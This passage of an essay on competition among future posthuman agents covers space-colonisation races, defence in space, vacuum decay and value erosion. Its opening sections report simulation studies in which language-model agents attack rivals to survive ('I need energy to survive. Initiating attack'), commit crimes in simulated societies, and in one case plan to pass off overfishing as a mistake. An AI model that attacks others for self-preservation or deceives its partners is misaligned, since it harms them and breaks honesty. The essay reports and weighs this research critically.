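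In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way of finding more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. One agent told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

Masumori and Ikegami see evidence of a survival instinct in the models. But when they added a sentence telling the models they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero. A tendency that depends so much on one sentence is weak evidence of a stable motive. They may also have run as few as six trials per model, since every rate they report is a multiple of one sixth.

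The effect of scarcity varies between experiments. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks disappeared when agents competed for the chance to reproduce instead of for survival. But in *TerraLingua* (2026), agents were most aggressive when food was plentiful, though they shared energy in every condition.

Chupilkin (2026) tested something close to the gunslingers' problem in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. In each round, two agents choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The agents are told that the best outcome is attacking a passive opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and, last, being attacked while doing nothing. Four models each played 20 games under each of four sets of conditions, for a total of 320 games.

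War broke out in 65% of the basic games, nearly always in the first round. The rate was 81% with three agents instead of two, and 100% when the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds. This fits a standard argument in game theory that agents have no reason to hold back in the last round, so they can't trust each other in the round before, and so on back to the start. When agents could send each other messages, only 42.5% of games ended in war, even though they were free to break any promise they made. In Fearon's model of bargaining, such messages change nothing, because a rational opponent ignores them. The messages evidently influenced the language models, as they often influence people, but they might not influence more calculating agents.

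In 2026, the company Emergence AI ran longer simulations. According to Euronews (2026), five worlds of ten agents each ran for just over two weeks. The agents had to earn energy, and the rules forbade theft, arson, violence, deception and hoarding. According to alphai.cz (2026), the world run by Claude had no crimes, the Gemini world had 683, and the Grok world had 183 before it collapsed after four days. A world of mixed models had 352, and seven of its agents died. The GPT-5 Mini world had only two crimes, but Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* reports that all ten agents died within a week because they neglected their own survival. With one world per model, we can't tell whether the differences came from the models' character or from luck.

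A small minority can also ruin an arrangement that suits everyone else. In *Social Priors* (2026), five agents shared a fishery that they could sustain if none took too much. Replacing one of them with a model trained to be antisocial was enough to break the cooperation. Before exceeding the agreed limit of ten tons, the antisocial model planned to pass the excess off as a mistake. The resulting competition was negative-sum, though no one used violence.

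These agents differ from posthuman ones in the ways that matter most to the argument. They learned their behaviour from human writing and from companies that trained them to be agreeable. They don't grow at different rates for long periods or design their own successors, and the simulations' designers set how much an attacker would gain. Their behaviour over time is a poor guide even to human behaviour. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that most of the models it tested matched people's first contributions to a common fund. In later rounds, people usually contribute less and less, but the models didn't. Letting members pay to punish one another raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible.

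Two experiments added selection, so that successful strategies spread through a population. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), agents played a repeated game, and 10 of 12 combinations of model and instructions showed a bias towards cooperation. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had agents write programs that could read each other's code before choosing a move, much as inspectable minds might. It then used the replicator equation to model competition between cooperative agents, deceptive agents and agents that simply sought the highest payoff. In a game about collecting coins, the payoff-seekers took over from almost any starting mixture, even though every program could be read by the others.

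## Competition for unclaimed space

In most of the wars considered so far, somebody already holds what the two sides are fighting over, or the sides could divide it. But much of what posthuman agents might want has no owner, and a race to claim it is the clearest case of competition without a victim.

A race for unclaimed space can still be negative-sum, because the racers may use up much of what they are racing for. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) makes the best-known argument that they would.

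### Seeds, colonies and oases

Hanson treats space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed is a craft carrying whatever it needs to start an economy. It lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which eventually spends its wealth launching more seeds. Many of these break down or hit dust on the way, and the survivors repeat the cycle.

Hanson assumes that whoever lands first gets a virgin oasis, because nobody can enforce any other rule when the seeds at the front may be travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a plain-language version of the argument set a million years from now, he explains that control would be lost once innovation slows. While the economy around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped forces to overrun colonists who break its rules. After innovation slows,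 the colonists have the same technology as their pursuers and a head start.

Colonists can choose how long to stay at an oasis and how far to send their seeds. Suppose that every colony can launch 1,024 seeds after 200 years of growth, that seeds fly at half the speed of light, and that every ten light-years of travel destroys half of those still flying.

| Distance each seed flies | Seeds that survive | Years per generation | Speed of advance (share of light speed) |
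|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 512 | 220 | 5% |
| 50 light-years | 32 | 300 | 17% |
| 100 light-years | 1 | 400 | 25% |

Colonists who make short hops have far more descendants, but colonists who fly 100 light-years at a time soon outrun them and find every oasis ahead unoccupied. Colonists who flew 110 light-years at a time would average only half a survivor per generation, so their line would die out.

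If a line at the front has more than one surviving seed per generation, it could trade the surplus for speed by leaving earlier or flying farther. Eventually some line does this and pulls ahead, and the process continues until no surplus is left and all the growth at each oasis goes into moving on. Hanson's first result is therefore that, at a stable frontier, an average of one seed from each oasis survives to settle another, whether the colony launched ten or ten trillion.

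Frontier colonists would have few luxuries and would not care what happened to an oasis after they left. Those who fell behind would mostly try to catch up. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

Hanson's argument applies only if colonists have varied and lasting habits, enough independence to act on them, and many generations of competition. He claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. His result concerns the share of seeds that fail, not the share of resources that the colonists burn. A colony might put everything it had built into seeds and still have used only a small part of its star.

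### Expanding first and living later

In 2012, Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Later writers call values like those of the Locusts "locust-like". If the Locusts were bound to win nearly everything, no one could do much to save the universe's resources for better purposes.

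Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost as competitive as the Locusts. They can expand just as the Locusts do until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start creating happy lives. Their probes need one extra instruction, either to change their behavior at the end or to obey later orders.

He estimated that the instruction might increase a probe's data by one part in a billion, since the probe must already carry an artificial mind, star maps and a vast library of technology. Data storage might be a small part of the probe's mass, next to its engines, shielding and factories, so the extra load might slow it by about one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days.

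A small difference in speed can still matter if the faster side wins every close race. Suppose the civilisations start ten light-years apart at the same moment, whoever reaches a place first keeps it permanently, and luck plays no part. Because the universe is expanding, even a probe travelling at almost the speed of light can never reach anything now more than about 15 billion light-years away. The slower civilisation's share of the space within that distance would be as follows.

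| Speed deficit | Slower civilisation's share |
|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 49.9% |
| One part in ten billion | 44% |
| One part in a billion | 3% |
| One part in 100 million | 0.003% |

Shulman's estimate could be a hundred times too low without making much difference, but if it were a thousand times too low, the Locusts would surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything. Luck would reduce the faster civilisation's advantage. A probe that is slower by one part in a billion arrives only 15 years late after travelling 15 billion light-years. If dust, detours and launch dates caused arrival times to vary by centuries, the slower civilisation would win almost half of the races. Shulman expected such variation to far outweigh the difference in speed.

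Hanson's later essay supports him on one point. In it, Hanson says that the race selects only weakly against leaving a few colonists behind to develop an oasis. Those colonists could repel later invaders, so they would determine what a region was like long after the frontier had passed. People who cared about something other than speed could therefore control the regions behind the frontier, even if the frontier itself was full of hurried travellers.

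Shulman's strategy requires patience, and he accepted that the Eudaimonians would at first burn resources for extra speed whenever this increased the total they could eventually use. They would stop as the universe filled up, because a colony with nowhere left to expand gains nothing from speed. The strategy also cannot be used by anyone who objects to expanding. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* argues that values which encourage expansion will be more common among the civilisations that expand most. That could be true even if Shulman is right, since a civilisation that prefers to stay at home does not compete for unclaimed space.

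### Long journeys and short ones

Selection on Hanson's frontier is strong because colonists stop often. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) models civilisations that have reached the limits of technology, can turn matter entirely into energy, and launch self-copying probes straight at distant galaxies. It assumes that nobody invades a settled system, because the owner could destroy the resources and leave the invader with a loss.

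Crossing the Milky Way in hops of 100 light-years takes about 1,000 generations, while a direct flight to another galaxy takes one. Suppose some habit reduces a lineage's descendants by 1% in each generation. If that lineage started as half of the population, it would still be 47% of it after ten generations, but only 0.004% after 1,000. Fewer generations also leave less time for new and faster kinds of colonist to appear.

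However, a fast probe can beat a slow one even within one generation. In Sandberg's model, if two groups start at the same place and time, the richer group gets everything, because it sends equally heavy probes to the same destinations and uses its extra resources to make them faster. The poorer group could send faster probes by concentrating on a few targets, but the richer one could do the same if it found out. Both therefore have a reason to keep their plans secret.

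A group with an initial lead can still lose. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe that takes 240 years to reach a destination 200 light-years away. Its rival's probe, limited to 55% of light speed, would take 361 years. But if the rival first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive in as little as 214 years. To win, it must gather resources for more than 7 but less than 40 years. The leader could have prevented this by settling the nearby stars itself.

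An agent can also gain by waiting for better technology. Over a billion light-years, at close to the speed of light, a probe that is faster by one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. In such a race, how much an agent's economy grows before launch could matter far more than the weight of Shulman's extra instruction.

Very long flights might still include stops. The expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, and according to Sandberg, a probe launched at half the speed of light would get 86% farther by stopping every billion years to accelerate again. Stops that rare would still produce far fewer generations than Hanson's frontier. A contributor to an online forum proposed that probes could instead gather matter and copy themselves in flight, which would again allow many generations. A critic replied that the probe would have to accelerate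 everything it gathered to its own speed, which would take a huge amount of energy.

### What extra speed buys

Accelerating a probe of mass m to speed v takes energy (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) and c is the speed of light. The quantity mc² is the probe's rest energy, the energy contained in its mass. As v approaches c, γ grows without limit, so each equal gain in speed takes more energy than the last.

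A probe also has to stop. Sandberg gives a formula for the fuel a perfect rocket would need to do this, and the third column below includes that fuel.

| Share of light speed | Kinetic energy, as a multiple of the probe's rest energy | Launch energy with braking fuel, as a multiple of the payload's rest energy | Years to cross 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 5.6 | 111,100 |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 86 | 101,000 |
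| 0.999 | 21.4 | 955 | 100,100 |

Going from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed takes about 3.5 times the kinetic energy, or 11 times the launch energy if the probe carries its own braking fuel. It shortens a trip across the galaxy by about 900 years, or less than 1%. A civilisation without rivals would have little reason to spend the extra energy. But if a rival is travelling at 0.99, arriving 900 years earlier could decide who gets the far side of the galaxy. If the rival then speeds up too, both have spent the extra energy and neither has gained an advantage.

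Under the same physics, a race for unclaimed space wastes a lot if rivals can keep using more resources to gain a lead, but little if they soon reach a speed that they can't usefully exceed. Sandberg gives reasons to expect such a limit. Near light speed, a speck of dust hits like a bomb, and thin interstellar gas strikes the probe as radiation. A cube-shaped probe one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997 of light speed, although a long, thin one could go faster.

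Sandberg also calculates how a civilisation should divide its mass between probes and the energy to launch them. If it wants to reach the whole accessible universe as early as possible, with every probe arriving at the same time, it should turn about 27% of the mass into probes and 73% into energy. The probes' average Lorentz factor (γ) is then 3.7, which corresponds to about 96% of light speed. With this split, the mass of one solar system could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probe towards each of 10²² stars. Sandberg concludes that a civilisation could settle the universe without wasting much of it.

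He allows two exceptions. If a route is so dangerous that almost every probe fails, a civilisation may have to send enormous numbers. And when rivals have reached the speed limit, each may keep launching probes as "lottery tickets", hoping one gets through first. This could consume any amount of resources.

The computer engineer Wei Dai made a similar argument in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. Strategy-stealing is the idea that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage. Dai objected that this works only if one side's loss is the other's gain, whereas agents racing to claim space can all lose by burning the resources they are competing for. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a very small fraction of resources could probably send an enormous number of probes at close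 to the maximum speed, so burning more would not help.

Dai answered with a model in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each chooses how much of its half to burn, and its share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total burned. If they burn equal amounts, they split the second galaxy equally, so together they would do best to burn almost nothing. But each would then gain by burning a little more than the other. This incentive disappears only when each has burned a quarter of a galaxy. Each ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy instead of nearly a whole one.

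More competitors make this worse. If ten players each own a tenth of the first galaxy, by the same calculation they burn 90% of it between them. But this result depends on the assumption that extra effort always helps. If burning more than a hundredth of a galaxy on probes makes no difference to who arrives first, two players who each burn that hundredth end up with 0.99 of a galaxy each, as Greenblatt's view would predict.

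Another participant had once thought Hanson was probably right about the waste, but had lowered the probability to about 30%. They pointed out that Hanson never estimated how much of the total his colonists would burn, and that it could be less than a millionth. Even if racers used most of the starlight available during the race, they would use only about one part in 100,000 of the total light, because a race across the Milky Way lasts about 100,000 years and a star like the Sun shines for about ten billion.

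That estimate assumes that stars burn at their natural rate. Dai suggested that advanced agents might convert matter to energy much faster, perhaps by feeding it to small black holes, and Sandberg's model also allows complete conversion. Racers who can do this have far more fuel to burn, and Dai expects them to use it, for example on more colony ships and armed escorts. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon extra probes stop improving the odds, and nobody in the discussion had a good estimate.

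Colonists can also waste resources by using them too early, not just by travelling fast. Sandberg cites an argument that resources are worth most in the very far future, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. A colonist who feared losing a star might use it up at once, even if the journey there had used few resources.

### When the race turns violent

A race for unclaimed space stays peaceful only if the losers accept the result, and they may not agree that the winner has claimed anything. Current law gives first arrivals little support. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars nations from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, using it or occupying it. In August 2025, Sean Duffy, then acting head of NASA, said the United States wanted to reach the best part of the Moon first and "claim that for America". *Return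 to the Moon* (Nelson and Schuman, 2026) reports that his statement got the attention of space lawyers around the world.

Removing material from space is easier to justify than claiming territory there. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on space governance, notes that American law allows companies to mine asteroids and that Japanese and American missions have brought back asteroid samples with little objection. If miners own what they extract but not the place it came from, they have a reason to extract it before others can.

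It may also be unclear how much a first arrival owns. If one seed lands on a small moon, a latecomer might regard the rest of the planetary system as unclaimed and settle one of its planets. The first agent might see this as an invasion. Each could then use force believing it was defending its own property.

Sunlight raises a similar problem. The essay considers rival owners of Dyson swarms, which are huge numbers of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. One owner could place its collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. The other swarms would lose their power, even though that owner had touched nobody's property and taken only light that nobody had yet caught. The owners might race inward until their collectors could no longer withstand the heat, or they might start shooting at each other.

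The period just after landing may be especially dangerous. According to the essay, the first group to reach a star system would probably arrive only a few years before the second, too little time to build strong defences. The essay predicts that attackers will have the advantage at this stage, which might last about 20 years, and that defenders will have it once the system is developed. Hanson similarly expects colonists behind the leading edge, where empty oases are scarce, to fight over newly occupied ones, but he thinks conquering an established colony would not be worthwhile.

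The conditions that make a race for unclaimed space less wasteful could also make it more violent. If physical limits keep all racers at nearly the same speed, the race uses less energy, but more rivals arrive within a few years of one another. If one racer is much faster, it may have centuries to fortify its new system before anyone else arrives, so there is little to fight about.

Some destinations will already have inhabitants, perhaps alien animals, a civilisation without spacecraft, or posthuman agents who settled there long ago and took no part in the race. A probe that dismantles an inhabited planet for parts is using violence, even if its makers chose the system from a great distance and believed it was empty. Hanson's model allows for such places, since the frontier can pass by an oasis that nobody happened to colonise, and he suggests that our solar system might be one.

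Expanding civilisations may also run into each other. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) models each one as growing in all directions until it meets another or the universe's accelerating expansion cuts it off. Civilisations that start far enough apart never meet. But agents produced by the same Singularity start side by side, so they would border one another from the beginning and have unclaimed space only in front of them.

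Cooperation could reduce the number of contested borders. Hanson describes "threads" of allied colonists who keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis, so that they clash mainly with neighbouring threads. In 1998, Dai had suggested to him that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out.

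Where two frontiers meet, an agent can no longer grow by finding empty systems. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that colonisation becomes enormously harder when the coloniser has to conquer occupied sites. An agent that had expanded only because empty systems were easy to take would then have good reason to stop. The race for empty systems would have selected for agents that reach them quickly, and those agents may not be good at conquest.

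## Whether held territory can be defended

Even an agent that is good at conquest will usually leave its neighbours alone if taking their territory uses up more resources than the territory is worth. The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to take something with those needed to protect it. If defence is easy, an agent will keep what it has even if its rivals outgrow it a thousandfold. A shrinking share is dangerous when attack is easy, and an agent that foresees its own decline then has a reason to strike early.

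Suppose an attacker must spend k units of resources to overcome each unit that a defender spends on defence, and that a successful attacker gets everything else the defender owns, undamaged. Attack is then unprofitable if the defender spends at least 1/(1 + k) of its holdings on defence, however large either side is. But a large attacker may accept a loss, out of hatred or fear, and the defender is safe from that only if it can withstand everything the attacker has. The table shows both thresholds for a defender with 1% of all resources and a single rival with the other 99%.

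| Attacker's spending needed per unit of defence | Share of its holdings the defender must spend to make attack unprofitable | Share it must spend to make conquest impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Not achievable |
| 9 | 10% | Not achievable |
| 99 | 1% | 100% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 1% |

If the defender's share later fell to 0.1%, the middle column would stay the same, but the 1% in the last row would rise to 10%. A slow grower therefore needs only a moderate defensive advantage against rivals that attack for profit, but an enormous one against rivals that want to eliminate the slow grower.

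Weak agents can also protect themselves by threatening retaliation. Assadi mentions North Korea, whose economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's. Its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. Such protection can disappear suddenly, even because of a defensive invention. If only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, Assadi writes, it might be able to conquer the world with its own.

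### Islands and isolated galaxies

Assadi treats a strong defensive advantage as one of three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. The other two, a world government and strong multilateral coordination, require someone to restrain the competitors. A group with a strong enough defence can ignore its competitors and keep customs that would otherwise put it at a fatal disadvantage.

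His historical example is the Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced foragers from good land on the main continents, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach the remotest islands. Some Andamanese still live by foraging. The sea protected them only until outsiders built better ships. Posthuman agents that relied on distance would also risk others developing the means to reach them, though the risk would be smaller if technology had already reached its limits.

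A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, suggested Afghanistan as an example of a small territory whose conquerors lose more than they gain by holding it. The reader exaggerated in calling it unconquerable since Alexander the Great, because Alexander and the Mongols both conquered it. But the Soviet Union and the United States both left, although either could have gone on fighting. In the terms of the table, conquering Afghanistan was possible but unprofitable.

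The expansion of the universe may eventually put some territory beyond the reach of attackers. Assadi cites the philosopher Toby Ord for the point that, in tens of billions of years, it will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely, making each group safe from the others. However, gravity holds the galaxies within a group together, so rivals in the same group will never get this protection from each other. The protection also comes very late compared with the first worked example, in which the slower agent fell to 1% of the total in 460 years.

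A group with uncompetitive values might compete hard until it was safe and only then live as it wished, much as Shulman's Eudaimonians do. Assadi points out that its members would have to give up present consumption for benefits in the very distant future, and he doubts that we can count on them doing so. He also thinks it is unclear whether technology will favour defence in the end.

### Hiding matter and energy

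Neighbours without an ocean between them might protect themselves by being hard for others to understand. In his 2010 slides *Complexity, Virtualization, and the Future of Cooperation*, Omohundro argues that physical conflict between very advanced agents becomes a contest over information. On his account, owning atoms or energy means knowing where they are and having the equipment to influence them. An agent that detects a projectile in time and can respond can catch it and gain its matter and energy. An attack therefore has to rely on something the defender doesn't know, or on a weakness in the defender's structure.

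A defender should therefore be hard to observe and predict, which conflicts with efficiency. Omohundro expects an agent with no enemies to be compact, with every atom in a known place and very little redundancy. He notes that this design would be very vulnerable in a conflict, so the design that grows fastest in peacetime may be the easiest to attack.

He also proposes "energy encryption". Energy can do useful work only for someone who knows how it is arranged. For example, someone could store energy in a million flywheels, half spinning clockwise and half anticlockwise, in a pattern that only the owner knows. The owner can draw power from every wheel, but a thief who connects them all to one shaft gets only heat, because the wheels work against each other.

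Omohundro only sketches this idea, and an obvious difficulty is that the thief can check which way each wheel is spinning before connecting it. In principle, this takes hardly any energy. At room temperature, the physical minimum for recording and later erasing one bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, less than a hundredth of what burning a single hydrogen molecule releases. So the secret pattern protects the energy only if the owner can also make the pattern hard to read. Raw materials are even harder to encrypt, since anyone who takes hydrogen can burn it.

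Omohundro's argument about computation is more developed. It relies on problems that are much easier to set than to solve. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can take an enormous amount of work. He assumes that P ≠ NP, a conjecture which implies that for some problems, answers can be checked quickly but no fast method can always find them. A weak agent could set a strong one a random problem of this kind and cooperate only if the strong agent solved it, which would use up the strong agent's computing power. This kind of asymmetry can offset a large difference in power. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of possibilities an attacker must try, so twenty extra bits cancel a millionfold advantage in computing power.

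The conjecture alone isn't quite enough, because it would make some problems hard, whereas a defender needs an easy way to produce problems that are nearly always hard. Computational asymmetry also protects secrets much better than it protects matter, because the strong agent doesn't need to guess the key to a rival's memory if all it wants is the metal in the memory chips.

Omohundro also draws on a theorem by the game theorist Abraham Neyman about repeated games with a known last round, like the ten-round game in which Chupilkin's language models always fought. Neyman showed that agents with too little memory to count the rounds can cooperate throughout, because neither can tell when the last round has come. Agents with somewhat larger memories can fill them with long passwords that they use to recognise each other. However, the theorem doesn't cover a first strike that ends the game.

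Omohundro concluded in a 2009 talk summary on his website, Self-Aware Systems, that the asymmetry "appears to allow some range of weaker entities to coexist with stronger entities", but he didn't say how much weaker they could be. In slides from the same talk, he listed as an open question whether the side with more matter and energy simply wins.

### Distance and warning

More recent analyses focus on distance. In a 2026 video, Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presented Millidge's analysis of a war between two civilisations at the limits of technology. Each controls a galaxy, and the galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart.

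The attacker could synchronise lasers across its galaxy and deliver 10³⁵ watts to a target the size of a planet. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the lasers could do it in about a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, but his figures give the longer time.) The victim would get no warning, because nothing can outrun the beam. But the attacker would be aiming with light that left the target 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could still hit stars and planets, because their movements are predictable, but it would almost certainly miss a small habitat that had changed course at random.

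Missiles could steer towards such a habitat as they approached, but they travel slower than light, so the defender might see them coming. The defender would only have to push them slightly off course. An invasion fleet would reveal its position by braking, and would then have to fight an established civilisation while millions of light-years from its own supplies.

Millidge's ideal defender takes its stars apart and spreads the hydrogen among billions of habitats on shifting orbits. It also keeps hidden weapons for retaliation and watches for self-copying probes that might enter undetected and build an army. Wiblin concludes that conquering such a civilisation would use more resources than it yielded, so each galaxy would probably stay with whoever settled it first.

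*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an online critique of Millidge's analysis, accepts the conclusion as probably right but disputes several steps. It calculates that deflecting a million-tonne missile at a distance of one light-hour would take about 10²⁰ joules, which is a large amount of energy. But accelerating the same missile to 90% of light speed takes more than 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much. If that ratio held for the whole war, a defender with 1% of all resources could make conquest impossible by using 0.01% of its share.

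The critique also objects that a laser beam spreads too much over such distances. It says the lasers would have to be 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres across, but its own formula gives about 10¹¹ metres for infrared light and a spot 300 kilometres in radius. That is less than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A swarm of collectors around a star could be that wide, although its parts would have to work together with extraordinary precision.

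Its most important objection is that Millidge assumes two equal sides, which nearly guarantees a stalemate. Unequal growth would make equal sides rare. A million-to-one advantage could make up for a very large difference in size, but only for a defender that had already dispersed, and dispersing has drawbacks. A commenter on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noted that the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets because they can't dodge quickly enough. A cautious agent would have to do without them, and might lose more output that way than it devoted to weapons.

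The defender's advantage also shrinks rapidly at shorter distances. The table assumes that the defender sees a missile at launch, and that a habitat changes its speed by one kilometre a second just after the attacker last sees it. It ignores gravity and the time missiles and habitats take to accelerate.

| Distance between rivals | Warning of a missile at 90% of light speed | Age of the attacker's information when a beam hits | Distance of the habitat from its expected position |
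|---|---|---|---|
| 8 light-minutes (Earth to Sun) | 1 minute | 17 minutes | 1,000 km |
| 4 light-years (nearest star) | 5 months | 8 years | 250 million km |
| 100,000 light-years (across the galaxy) | 11,000 years | 200,000 years | 0.7 light-years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 280,000 years | 5 million years | 17 light-years |

Agents produced by the same Singularity would begin in the first row, or on a single planet. Wiblin calls humanity maximally vulnerable today because everyone lives on one body whose orbit is predictable for billions of years. He thinks people could almost certainly scatter backups around the solar system within 1,000 years. But an economy of fast-growing agents could become extremely unequal long before then, so the weak might have no good defence when they most needed one.

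Some writers expect attackers to have the advantage. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that military conflict in space favours whoever takes the initiative, and that the best defence is an immediate counterattack. He thinks deterrence and arms control can reduce the danger, so war isn't inevitable. *Colder Wars*, an essay on gwern.net, predicts that mutual deterrence will fail in outer space and that pre-emptive strikes are "nigh-guaranteed". That prediction is most plausible for civilisations that a single strike could destroy, because one already scattered across a galaxy would survive to retaliate.

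### Arms races and weapons that capture nothing

In his July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith said he was surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that defence will dominate in space. If they are wrong, he warned, peaceful agents could end up in arms races with locust-like ones. Most rivals would gain from a treaty limiting weapons, but an agent that enjoyed building them would not, and its neighbours would have to keep up. In the first table, a defender with 1% of all resources and a 999-to-1 advantage would have to devote a tenth of its holdings to defence to withstand a rival that put everything into weapons. At 99 to 1, it would have to devote all of them.

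A commenter on the talk put the probability of defence dominance at about 80%, and estimated that doing nothing about locust-like agents would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value. The commenter argued that reaching distant places quickly takes a lot of resources, so whoever arrives first can protect them with a small fraction of their resources. The 80% is a personal judgement, and the step to 20% also assumes that locust-like agents would ruin everything if attack were easy and almost nothing if it weren't. Another commenter observed that a drawback of easy defence is that nobody could use force to rescue the victims of a cruel regime in another star system.

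The 80% applies only to attacks that aim to capture resources. The same commenter treated vacuum decay separately, because it captures nothing. Empty space may not be in its most stable state. If it isn't, a violent enough event might create a bubble of a more stable state, which would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Based on what well-informed people had said, the commenter guessed there was about a 40% chance that agents in our universe could cause this.

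If vacuum decay could be triggered deliberately, an agent with very few resources might be able to destroy far larger ones. Armour, dispersal and early warning would be of little use to the larger agents, who would have to prevent anyone within reach from triggering it. If a million agents had the means, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given century, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%. Even an agent that never meant to trigger the decay could threaten to, and so extort resources or protect a tiny territory. Only cosmic expansion offers a reliable defence, because the bubble of decayed vacuum could never reach galaxies that were already receding too quickly.

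### Software and minds

A software agent can lose its territory to a malicious message, without any physical attack. The message travels at the speed of light and takes very little energy to send, so distance delays the attack but does little to weaken it. If habitats that have scattered to avoid missiles all run the same program, a message that takes over one can take over the rest. Exact copying would protect an agent from mutations, but it makes such a takeover easier to spread. The agent could vary its programs, but that would bring back some of the variety that selection acts on.

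Software also has defences that planets lack. An agent that finds a flaw can send the repair to every copy, and mathematical proofs can rule out some kinds of flaw in advance. Computational asymmetry is more useful for software, because an attacker that wants control of a program may need the secret key. An agent could also refuse all messages, but it could not then trade or check that its neighbours were keeping a treaty. Omohundro proposes that agents hide their structure in wartime but reveal their source code in peacetime to prove their good intentions. These proposals are in tension, because an enemy could search the revealed code for weaknesses.

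Persuasion might work where force and hacking failed. Carlsmith includes it among the ways agents with good values could lose, since some values may be easier to spread than others. An agent could be talked into giving up a galaxy without any violence. Uploads might be especially easy to persuade, because a rival that had obtained a copy of one could test arguments on the copy, resetting it after each failure, until it found one to use on the original.

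## Which values would survive peaceful competition

The future could be terrible even if defence is easy, every agent keeps what it owns, and nobody uses force. It would depend on which agents end up holding most of the universe and what they do with it. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom described two ways competition could eliminate everything people value without violence.

### Minds that hire out their thinking

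In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it becomes possible to separate the parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can save money by hiring an arithmetic module. It might then hire a language module, and finally an "executive" module that examines its goals and manages its affairs. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves, as some people like to grow their own vegetables, but they would be less efficient, and others would gradually outcompete them.

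Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so the market would favour standard parts. Eventually, only modules and vast networks of them might remain, with no whole minds. Bostrom compares such networks to corporations and states, which most people think are not conscious, although their members are. A world of networks with no people in them could be far richer and more capable than ours, yet nobody would be there to benefit. Bostrom objects to the lack of consciousness in such a world, but he doesn't mind that its inhabitants would be machines.

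Splitting minds up might not be efficient. Bostrom concedes that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module built to match it. If so, bundles of modules roughly the size of a human mind could remain the best design. He sees no compelling reason to expect this, because the design of human minds may be best only for brains, which can't copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data. It is also uncertain whether the networks would lack consciousness, because nobody knows what makes a brain conscious. A network whose modules were as closely connected as the parts of a brain might be conscious as a whole.

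### Work without end

In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious but never do anything for its own sake. People enjoy humour, love, games, art and friendship partly because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. If endless repetitive work became the best way to compete, selection would favour agents that did nothing else. Bostrom imagines them working to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

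There is some reason to hope that play would survive. Even our Pleistocene ancestors did many things with no obvious practical use, perhaps because dancing or joking well is a hard-to-fake sign of health and intelligence, much like a peacock's tail. Bostrom doubts that this would protect such activities. Animals often display to attract mates, but uploads can reproduce by copying themselves. Agents might also have easier ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches, and an auditor could inspect an artificial mind directly. Even if extravagant display survived, it might not be worth having. For example, the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest competed for status by publicly destroying large amounts of wealth at ceremonies.

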